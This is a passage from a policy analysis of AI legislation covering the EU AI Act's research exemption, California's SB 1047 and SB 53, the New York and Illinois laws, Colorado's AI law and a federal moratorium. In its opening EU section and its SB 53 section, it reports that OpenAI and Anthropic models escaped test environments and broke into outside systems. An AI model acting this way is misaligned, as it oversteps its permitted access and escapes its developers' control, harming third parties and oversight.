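It is hard to say whether the Act applies. Its scope clause, which Osborne Clarke (2026) reproduces with the July amendments, covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". The Act defines placing on the market as supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of business, and an agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone. Another clause exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told Euronews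 that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged escapes.

Other parts of the text suggest that the duties begin before a model is released. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties run from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. But that wording follows the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which a court need not accept.

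The Commission and its officials have offered at least three ways round the exemption:

- Internal use may itself count as placing a model on the market, the Commission told MLex (2026). The Act's preamble gives this some support. It excuses purely internal use only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.
- An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus leaving a laboratory. It is a sensible policy, but the Act does not say that an effect on the market amounts to entering it.
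- The escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to the people who spoke to Bloomberg. This fits the duty to consider risks from development, provided that the model falls under the Act in the first place.

A fourth route is to argue that the escaped models were undergoing "testing in real-world conditions", which the exemption does not cover. This is harder than it looks, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. The models did act in the real world, but neither company intended its model to attack anybody.

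The answer may differ from model to model. If a company was testing a model that it already sold in Europe, the exemption for work before release helps it little. The hardest case is a model that its developer never intends to sell. An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach, according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Andrš argues that companies cannot assume such models are out of scope. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to state its interpretation promptly. He told MLex that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad.

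Dates may matter too. Both companies disclosed their breaches before the power to fine began on 2 August, and their lawyers will probably point that out, though the duties had already applied for a year. The Commission may have a stronger case on reporting. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

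Haste explains only part of the conflict between the AI Act's research exemption and its duties for general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament had both drafted exemptions for research on AI systems before the final talks, when the bill was still mostly about products. Such an exemption is harmless for a recruitment tool, which cannot reject applicants until someone uses it. In December 2023 negotiators kept the exemption and added new duties for models that can be dangerous while still in the laboratory, but did not say which should prevail. With a few more weeks of drafting, negotiators might have noticed the conflict, though few people then worried about a model escaping during testing.

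The Omnibus gave legislators a second chance to address internally used models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a December 2025 paper by Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, set out the arguments for and against covering them. Parliament and the Council were then just starting work on the Omnibus, so the arguments were available before they finished it. They changed deadlines, definitions and penalties for smaller companies but left the scope clause as it was, and signed the result on 8 July, shortly before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Most of the people involved were trying to meet the August deadline for other parts of the Act.

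Even if the scope of the rules were clear, the remedies would still be in dispute. Scannell told MLex that the AI Office cannot remove a model from the European market and can at most impose fines. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the office can ultimately restrict or recall a dangerous model. The text is closer to Benifei's view, since it lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and lets it fine a developer that refuses. These measures do little about a model that was never for sale. For such cases, Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators spell out what precautions they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed the problem. He also wants them to check whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept the promises they made by signing the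 code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident.

The cleanest solution would be to amend the Act so that the research exemption ends when a model acts outside its test environment. However, only the Commission can formally propose such an amendment, and in September its spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Proposing an amendment now would also give OpenAI and Anthropic an argument that the existing text does not cover them.

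## California's vetoed bill and the law that followed it

The EU's negotiators had an existing bill to amend, but California state senator Scott Wiener had to start from scratch and needed two attempts to get a law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed the second, SB 53, which requires much less of AI developers.

### Whether SB 1047 was hasty

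Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, was discussing AI safety with researchers by the spring of 2023. That September he published an outline called SB 294, an "intent bill" that stated what he hoped to do but could not become law in that form. Under the plan described in his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, developers of the most advanced models would have to test them, disclose how they would respond to signs of danger, and accept strong liability for foreseeable harm. Cloud companies would have to check who their largest customers were. Wiener promised to collect comments through the autumn.

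State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Committees in both houses examined it, and legislative staff wrote a 38-page analysis for one of the first hearings. Both houses passed the final version at the end of August, by about three to one.

In May, some critics said that Wiener was rushing the bill. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) answered that it was going through the usual process and that his outline had been public for eight months. The timeline supports his answer, since almost a year passed between the outline and the final vote, far longer than Congress took to pass the PATRIOT Act. He also wrote that no existing model had the hazardous capabilities the bill addressed and that the next generation probably wouldn't either, so he wasn't claiming that disaster was close.

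The long consultation was less useful than it sounds, because the outline gave critics little to examine. Akin Gump's *California Senate Bill 294* (2023) pointed out that the outline did not define a "frontier" model. Someone who released modified models online could not have known whether the rules would apply to them. When Wiener introduced the full text, his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* promised that start-ups developing less powerful models would have no new duties. By May he had conceded that the wording might burden small developers and academics, and he was meeting open-source developers to discuss changes.

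SB 1047 was not hasty in the way that the laws of 2001 and 2002 were. But its detailed wording first appeared in a bill already before the legislature, where opponents could use every mistake to organise against it. Publishing a full draft in the autumn of 2023 might have exposed the mistakes with less harm to the bill, if enough people had read it.

### What the original text required

The first version was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out the model having a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. A developer that could rule this out would have had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

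Any other developer could still train the model, but had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol and test the model after training. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and certify its compliance every year. The state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. Operators of large computing clusters had to check their customers, and both they and the developers had to publish their prices.

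Staff of an Assembly committee strongly supported the bill, yet their California Legislature analysis of 18 June found a series of drafting errors. The committee proposed these changes:

| Provision | Problem | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exemption for models that their developer judged safe | The developer had to judge a model before it existed | Removed the exemption |
| Definition of "developer" | It excluded computing clusters, so a company that bought its own cluster might escape | Defined a developer as whoever trains the model |
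| Exemption for derivative models | A developer could copy its own model and call the copy a derivative | Made developers responsible for both |
| Duty to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model | The word might require only an effort not to release it | Prohibited release |
| "Full shutdown" of a model and its copies | Open-source developers feared it covered copies they no longer controlled | Limited shutdown to copies the developer controls |

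The California Chamber of Commerce called the first of these a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models. The contradiction was real, but it would not have prevented training, because a developer could give up the exemption and train the model with the required precautions.

Fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model a little more training, was a harder problem. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a modified copy unless another party had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to modify it, nearly a third of the compute threshold for a covered model. The committee's staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at about 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures,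 OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

Later amendments reduced this problem without solving it. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that, under the final rule, the original developer was still responsible for a copy that someone else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. A company such as OpenAI, which keeps its models on its own servers, can monitor how customers modify them, but Meta could not do this because it let anyone download its Llama models. The bill required Meta only to take reasonable care, but it was unclear what that meant for a model anyone could retrain.

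### Why opponents stayed opposed

By the end of August, Wiener had dropped the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division. He had also replaced the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. These changes lost him some goodwill among people who wanted a stricter bill. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), in *California SB 1047*, wrote that the technology lobby had turned a watchdog into a lapdog, because the attorney general could now sue only after a model had caused harm. This overstates the change, because the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation and seek penalties for an imminent threat to public safety.

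Fortune (2024) reported that California legislators were considering dozens of AI bills that session, and that this one drew national attention because of pushback from Silicon Valley. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, former Speaker of the US House. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic came to view it favorably after Wiener accepted some of its suggestions.

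The amendments corrected the wording but did not resolve the main disagreement. Wiener wanted the company that trains a model to share responsibility if someone uses it to cause a catastrophe, while the Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest with the person who intended the harm. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta also complained that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist" and fragment regulation. Redrafting the bill could not satisfy anyone who thought that only Congress should regulate these models.

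Some critics repeated objections that amendments had already addressed. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that gathered accounts from the bill's supporters, singles out an article by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. When she published it in August, the shutdown requirement already covered only models under the developer's control. Pelosi and other members of Congress then cited her article.

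The order in which the bill's opponents appeared is relevant to the dispute between Green-Lowe and Leicht over whether early bills create their own opposition. POLITICO reported that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill as originally introduced. Opposition from such groups fits Green-Lowe's view that industry will resist any bill. Many open-source developers and academics joined the opposition months later and objected to particular clauses. A better first draft might have kept some of them neutral, as Leicht's view suggests.

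### Four explanations of the veto

Supporters mostly blamed the veto on lobbying and the governor. Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Astral Codex Ten cites this poll and suggests that Newsom listened instead to wealthy investors such as Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021. The evidence shows that these investors had access to Newsom, but not that they changed his mind.

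Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies instead of models, thought Newsom was right. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he argued that the bill covered too much. It would have created a liability regime, customer checks at data centres, an auditing industry with its own regulator, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. Only liability had received much public debate. He advised supporters to divide the bill and work on audits, whistleblowers or transparency separately.

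The bill was broad partly because its sponsors wanted different things. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode Justice, a youth group, were worried about catastrophic risk. The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, wanted the public to share in the benefits of AI and proposed the computing cluster. SB 1047 combined separate measures for these two goals instead of the single shared measure that Stix and Maas had recommended, though the cluster attracted little opposition.

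In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) attributed part of the uproar to the first draft, which they said contained arguably unnecessary features, such as the perjury penalty, and unfamiliar legal language that might have affected open models. They considered the final bill fairly conventional, since negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care. They wanted later bills to keep its approach of trusting companies but verifying their claims.

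Leicht was less concerned with why the bill failed than with the organised opposition it left behind. The second bill is a partial test of all four explanations, because Newsom was still governor and most of the same lobbyists were active.

### Newsom's "empirical trajectory analysis"

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but the natural reading is that lawmakers should measure how models' abilities are changing and base the rules on where those abilities are heading.

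Newsom's request for evidence was fair, because SB 1047 concerned models that did not yet exist and the case for it depended on a forecast. Some evidence was available, including a warning from Anthropic, quoted by Kohler and Klaus, that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years. But the companies held most of the relevant test results, and SB 1047 would have required them to record their tests and publish their safety protocols. Newsom was asking for evidence while rejecting a bill that would have produced some of it, a problem that Casper and colleagues later described. He also pointed to work by the US AI Safety Institute, but much of that work depended on an executive order that Trump revoked less than four months later.

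Newsom's other main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security. Mowshowitz, in a line-by-line reply on thezvi, did not believe that Newsom would have signed a bill with wider coverage. Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 supports this view, because that law also applies only to models above a compute threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for the richest companies. If size had been the decisive objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The difference in how much the two bills required of companies better explains why he vetoed one and signed the other.

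### The expert report and its policy window

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state develop better rules. They were Li, whose article had been useful to the bill's opponents; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

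*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents, but did not endorse any bill. It also reviewed what had changed since the veto, which gave Newsom something close to a trajectory analysis. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks. Almost all of this evidence came from the companies' own reports, which no American law required them to publish.

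The group also argued that governments can rely on evidence from models, simulations and historical comparisons, as well as from harm that has already happened. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

They wrote that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". Their main example is the internet, whose designers built the first networks for a small group of people who trusted one another. Researchers were writing about computer crime and weak security by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5 and 10 percent of connected machines within a day. Officials prosecuted the student, but nobody rebuilt the network, and by 2002 the security flaws were effectively permanent.

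This is good evidence that early technical choices can be hard to reverse. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because the example includes no bill that lawmakers could have passed in 1976 but not in 1990. In the terms used earlier, the internet's designers missed a prevention window, but the sentence about policy windows could lead legislators to think of a political one. Bommasani and colleagues were more careful than people who quoted them, writing that the opportunity "may not" last and that they were uncertain whether the most extreme warnings about AI were right.

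Another of their examples is a case against accepting whatever can pass. The first federal rule on cigarettes, in 1966, required a mild one-line warning that tobacco companies had lobbied for in place of something stronger. Weaker federal rules then kept states from going further. Although the first rule was timely, it helped the industry for years.

### SB 53 and what the extra year changed

When the final report appeared, Wiener had already introduced SB 53, which was then almost entirely about whistleblowers and the public computing cluster. He then added duties based on the group's recommendations and spent the summer narrowing them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists 13 significant changes that answered opponents' concerns.

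| | SB 1047 as passed (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train, and operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Follow a safety protocol, be able to shut models down, test before release, and release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report with each new model |
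| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Liability | A specific duty of reasonable care, with damages if the state sues | No new duty of care, but developers may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
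| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |

California lost little time by waiting for SB 53. SB 1047's audits and penalties for harm would have begun on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. The vetoed bill would have required safety protocols earlier, but the leading companies had already promised to publish similar documents.

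The weaker duties in SB 53 were the greater loss. For the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, compared with $1 million under SB 53. Before Wiener's concessions, SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million and required audits from 2030. People injured by a model can still sue for negligence, so the loss of the liability clause matters less than it appears to. But no state official can now block a model's release on the ground that its risks are unreasonable.

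The change to incident reporting already looks like a mistake. To satisfy opponents, Wiener limited some categories of critical incident to those that hurt someone. A developer that loses control of a model has to report this only if it causes death or injury, or falls under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been hurt when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, so the companies could argue that they didn't have to report the break-ins to California. SB 1047 fits the break-ins much better, because it would have covered a model that acted without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, whenever the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

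In return, California gained SB 53, a law with fewer obvious flaws. It does not require customer checks or price lists, or make developers answer for strangers' modifications. It also expressly covers models that a company uses only internally, which EU legislators left unclear. Large developers must assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and regularly send the state confidential summaries. The state can fine a company for breaking its own published safety rules, even if no harm results.

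SB 53 was also much less divisive. An earlier version passed the state Senate 37 to 0, and Anthropic supported it. Two industry groups opposed the September version outright, and three others said they would drop their opposition if Wiener amended it further. Leicht had expected the 2024 opponents to be stronger next time. They did not defeat SB 53, though the list of 13 changes suggests they had learned to bargain. They could also hope that Congress would override state laws.

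Ball's advice fits this record best. Wiener kept transparency and whistleblower protection and dropped most of the rest, and Newsom signed the bill. That does not rule out the supporters' explanation, since investors may have lobbied Newsom less once the bill threatened them less. Some supporters had warned that the industry would face a harsher bill if it killed SB 1047, but the next bill was milder.

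Eleveld and Jaisimha feared that a weak law would let legislators believe they had dealt with AI. This has not happened so far. Within 15 months of SB 53's signature, Newsom was trying to strengthen the law, and so was Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had examined both of Wiener's bills.

### New York and Illinois

In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores made an explicit policy-window argument for his own bill, the RAISE Act. He gave his talk *Frontier Model Safety* to AI safety researchers in June 2025, less than two weeks before the state Senate's session ended. He cited Anthropic's call for action within 18 months and the California group's sentence about policy windows, which had already appeared in the group's draft. "Speed is of the essence", he said. He admitted that he did not agree with everything in his bill, and asked the researchers to support it as something to build on.

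He also gave reasons for working in the states. New York enacted 774 laws in 2023, while Congress enacted 27. He had once passed a state bill in four weeks, though he did not recommend that pace for AI. He added that 50 legislatures meant 50 chances to succeed. This last point weakens his case for urgency, because if advocates can try again in another state, or in the same state a year later, they lose less by missing one deadline.

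Bores's version required large developers to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor, disclose serious incidents and protect employees who raised concerns. The legislature passed the bill that June, but Governor Hochul signed it only in December, after negotiations had moved it towards SB 53. The deadline therefore produced a commitment to act, and the governor settled much of the content later, as in the pattern Øvald found. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, the limit Wiener had first proposed.

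In Illinois, missing the first window led to a stronger law a year later. Bores said in June 2025 that a transparency bill there had come very close to passing before the session ended. Legislators took up the subject again, and the governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Wiener had tried and failed to require them in both of his bills.

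The late start for audits also addresses a criticism of SB 1047 that Kohler and Klaus recorded. Opponents argued that compulsory audits would entrench a young field's practices before anyone knew which were best. Illinois has given auditors about a year and a half to develop standards, though that may not be enough.

### Whether SB 53 needed SB 1047 to fail

Evidence suggests that the failed bill helped SB 53. Newsom created the expert group because he had vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener built SB 53 on its recommendations. The veto message said that "safety protocols must be adopted", which would have made a second veto awkward to explain. The Assembly committee names SB 1047 among the sources of SB 53, and many of the definitions that staff had fixed in 2024 needed no further repair. SB 53 also looked moderate beside its predecessor, and companies that had fought a duty of care could accept a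 publication requirement.

Other changes between 2024 and 2025 could have led to a similar law even without the fight over the vetoed bill. The companies' own test results had become more worrying. Most leading developers signed the EU's code of practice in the summer of 2025, so they were already preparing much of what SB 53 requires.

Newsom might even have signed a narrow bill in 2024. Ball noted that Newsom, by his own count, signed 17 other AI bills from that session. One of them, AB 2013, required developers to publish information about their training data, so he did not object to transparency as such. But a modest bill on catastrophic risk might have attracted little notice, and without a public fight he would have had less reason to commission an expert report. Wiener could have tested this by introducing transparency and whistleblower protection as a separate bill in February 2024,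 but he put everything into SB 1047.

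## Colorado's AI law and the attempt to block state laws

In May 2024, while California's legislators were still amending SB 1047, Colorado passed a law about a different danger, AI systems that discriminate against people applying for jobs, loans or homes. A year later, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. The AI safety field led neither effort. The Colorado law's sponsors cared about civil rights and consumer protection, and the moratorium's backers wanted to spare technology companies from dozens of different state laws. Both groups were hurrying to meet legislative deadlines.

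### Four weeks in Denver

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic leader of Colorado's Senate, introduced SB 24-205 on 10 April 2024, four weeks before the session ended. The Senate passed it by 23 to 11 on 3 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The House passed an amended version by 41 to 22 on 8 May, the last day of the session, and the Senate accepted the changes that day.

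The text was older than the timetable suggests. Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun (2024) that a Connecticut bill had influenced his own. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, traced its origins to model legislation by Workday, which sells software for managing staff. Workday said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. The Connecticut bill failed that spring, reportedly because the governor threatened a veto, which left Colorado as the only state with rules that Workday had hoped others would adopt too.

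The law covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing or similar opportunities. Developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it. A company that followed certain steps would be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless shown otherwise. Developers had to give customers documentation and publish a summary of their systems. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's likely effects, check it every year and notify the people it affected. Those people could correct wrong data and appeal unfavourable decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000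 per violation.

According to DataGuidance's *Colorado* (2024), the original bill would have taken effect in July 2025 and required developers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training content, much as the EU's AI Act does. Legislators dropped those duties and delayed the start to 1 February 2026.

### A law that its governor wanted changed

The day before the final votes, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis for a veto. It complained that, before Rodriguez introduced the bill, nobody had analysed which gaps existing law left. The Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, thought the definition of AI could describe all software. It also pointed out that people would not know whether a decision was discriminatory, so they could appeal any decision they disliked. Those appeals would be expensive for companies, but a right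 to appeal only proven discrimination would have been useless to most applicants.

Other critics thought the law was too weak. Scherer disliked its enforcement provisions, its exemption for small businesses and its protection of trade secrets, though he said the bill was as good as he could hope for. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, had testified against the bill.

Polis signed the bill on 17 May "with reservations" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reports. He had told reporters that the long delay before the law took effect would leave ample time for this. In June he, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser publicly promised to narrow the definition of AI, concentrate the duties on developers and rely more on investigations after the fact. The official plan from the start was therefore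 to pass the law and repair it later, which makes Colorado a direct test of the claim that advocates can accept a flawed law because someone will fix it.

### From repair to repeal

The 2025 session ended without a fix to the law. Rodriguez presented his plan only near the end, and when it failed he also dropped an attempt to delay the law, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025). That August, Polis called a special session, mainly to close a $750 million state budget shortfall, and added the AI law to its agenda.

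Rodriguez had warned that the session would be too short for a deal, but by Sunday 24 August the sponsors thought they had one that would simplify the disclosures and change how developers and deployers shared liability, according to the Alamosa Citizen. The deal collapsed on Monday. Rodriguez told the Senate that consumer advocates, unions, educators and other businesses had come together, but that "big tech" would not accept the liability, as The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. He replaced the whole bill with a postponement of the law to 30 June 2026. Representative Brianna Titone, another lead sponsor, took her name off the bill in protest. The Senate passed the postponement 32 to 2.

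Polis then assembled a working group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts, which met in private from October, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026). On 17 March 2026 he announced that its members unanimously supported a new framework. Rodriguez introduced it as SB 26-189 on 1 May, with co-sponsors from both parties, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The replacement took 13 days from introduction to signature, compared with 37 for the 2024 law. Unlike in 2024, the main interest groups had agreed on the content before the bill appeared.

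The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the earlier provisions and starts again with "automated decision-making technology".

| | SB 24-205 (signed 2024) | SB 26-189 (signed 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | AI that makes an important decision or is a substantial factor in it | Technology that uses personal data and materially influences an important decision |
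| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | None, though existing discrimination laws still apply |
| Impact assessments and yearly reviews | Required of deployers | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice to people affected | Required | Required, with an explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable decision |
| Human review | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
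| Time to correct a violation | No fixed period | 60 days, unless the violation is knowing or repeated |

As of early December 2026, the 2024 law has never taken effect, and its replacement does not start until 1 January 2027. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same day, so the dispute over the content continues. In October, the U.S. Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC, a privacy group, asked for stronger rules at the same time.

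A lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI makes the compliance date somewhat uncertain. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended. As of 20 November, however, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still treated 1 January as the compliance date.

### Who repaired the law, and for whom

Businesses gained the most from the rewrite. Their representatives had asked for less paperwork and less liability, and the new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the reports to the state. The governor who appointed the working group had wanted a lighter law since 2024. Loren Furman, head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, was a member of the group, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*.

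Consumer advocates did keep some protections. People will learn when a machine has influenced a decision about them, and can ask for the reasons, correct wrong data and seek a human review. The new text omits the general exemption for small businesses, which Scherer had thought too broad. It also voids contract terms that would make an employer pay for a software company's part in unlawful discrimination, or vice versa. The provision allowing 60 days to correct violations expires in 2030, so this sunset clause will make the law stricter. But the legislature set aside only $46,190 for the attorney general's office to implement the law in its first budget year, enough for less than half of one position.

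The two sides' bargaining positions help explain the result. If legislators did nothing, the 2024 law would take effect, which should have given consumer advocates the kind of leverage that expiry dates gave critics of the PATRIOT Act. But that leverage was weak because most legislators were willing to move the date. In August 2025 technology companies could refuse a compromise that other businesses had accepted, since the likely alternative was a delay that also suited them. The long lead time that persuaded Polis to sign also gave the law's opponents two years to take it apart, using a policy window they hadn't opened.

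Federal pressure also contributed to the rewrite, though less than it might seem. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (Goodwin, 2026) links the rewrite to the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. President Trump's order against those laws came in December 2025, while the working group was meeting, and may have persuaded consumer advocates to settle for less. But Polis had been asking for a narrower law since the day he signed the first one. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, three weeks after the working group had finished, so the suit cannot have shaped the framework.

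Rodriguez defended the replacement as an "appropriate balance", according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). The 2024 law probably helped him get it, because business groups would have had little reason to spend five months negotiating with consumer advocates if no law had been due to take effect. But no company ever had to follow the 2024 rules, so the negotiators in 2026 had no record of which assessments found discrimination or how many people appealed.

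Acting first also did not bring Coloradans earlier protection. Colorado's law is not in force, while Mills reports that Connecticut, whose bill failed in 2024, has had an AI law in force since October 2026. Among other things, Connecticut's law requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. The comparison is rough because the two states' laws cover different subjects.

### A moratorium inside a budget bill

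The push to block state AI laws also began with an existing proposal, a moratorium that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had put forward in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025, and House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Microsoft, Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

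Preemption, which means overriding state laws with a federal one, would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans had 53. But the moratorium was in a budget bill being passed under reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority. The bill was also a must-pass for party leaders, and it contained the president's tax cuts, so a Republican who disliked the moratorium could defeat it on final passage only by voting against the tax cuts too. Leaders wanted the bill finished by 4 July, which left little time for objections. The House passed it by one vote in May. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had voted for it without knowing it contained the moratorium.

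Every part of a reconciliation bill must affect federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws does not. The Senate committee's text of 5 June therefore linked the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband grants, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains. States that regulated AI would risk losing money for rural internet connections. Axios (2025) lists the threat to these popular grants among the reasons some Republicans turned against the moratorium.

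Some Republican senators objected to the moratorium's substance, arguing that it would let AI-made impersonation videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup (2025). It would have suspended state rules without creating any federal ones. By the end of June, its opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

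The people who opposed the clause agreed on very little else. In a few weeks they had formed the kind of alliance that Stix and Maas recommended to AI researchers, though this was much easier for them because they only had to agree to delete a clause. The clause's backers had a text and a bill to attach it to, but they had not first won over the governors and attorneys general whose powers it would suspend.

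### The vote of 99 to 1

An amendment to remove the moratorium also needed only a simple majority. All 47 Democrats and allied independents opposed the moratorium, so four Republican votes would be enough. Cruz tried to keep the vote of Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared that the moratorium would block state laws on children's safety and privacy. Over the last weekend of June, they agreed to cut it to five years and exempt certain state laws. IAPP reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the new version "does nothing to protect kids or consumers". Within a day or so, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium.

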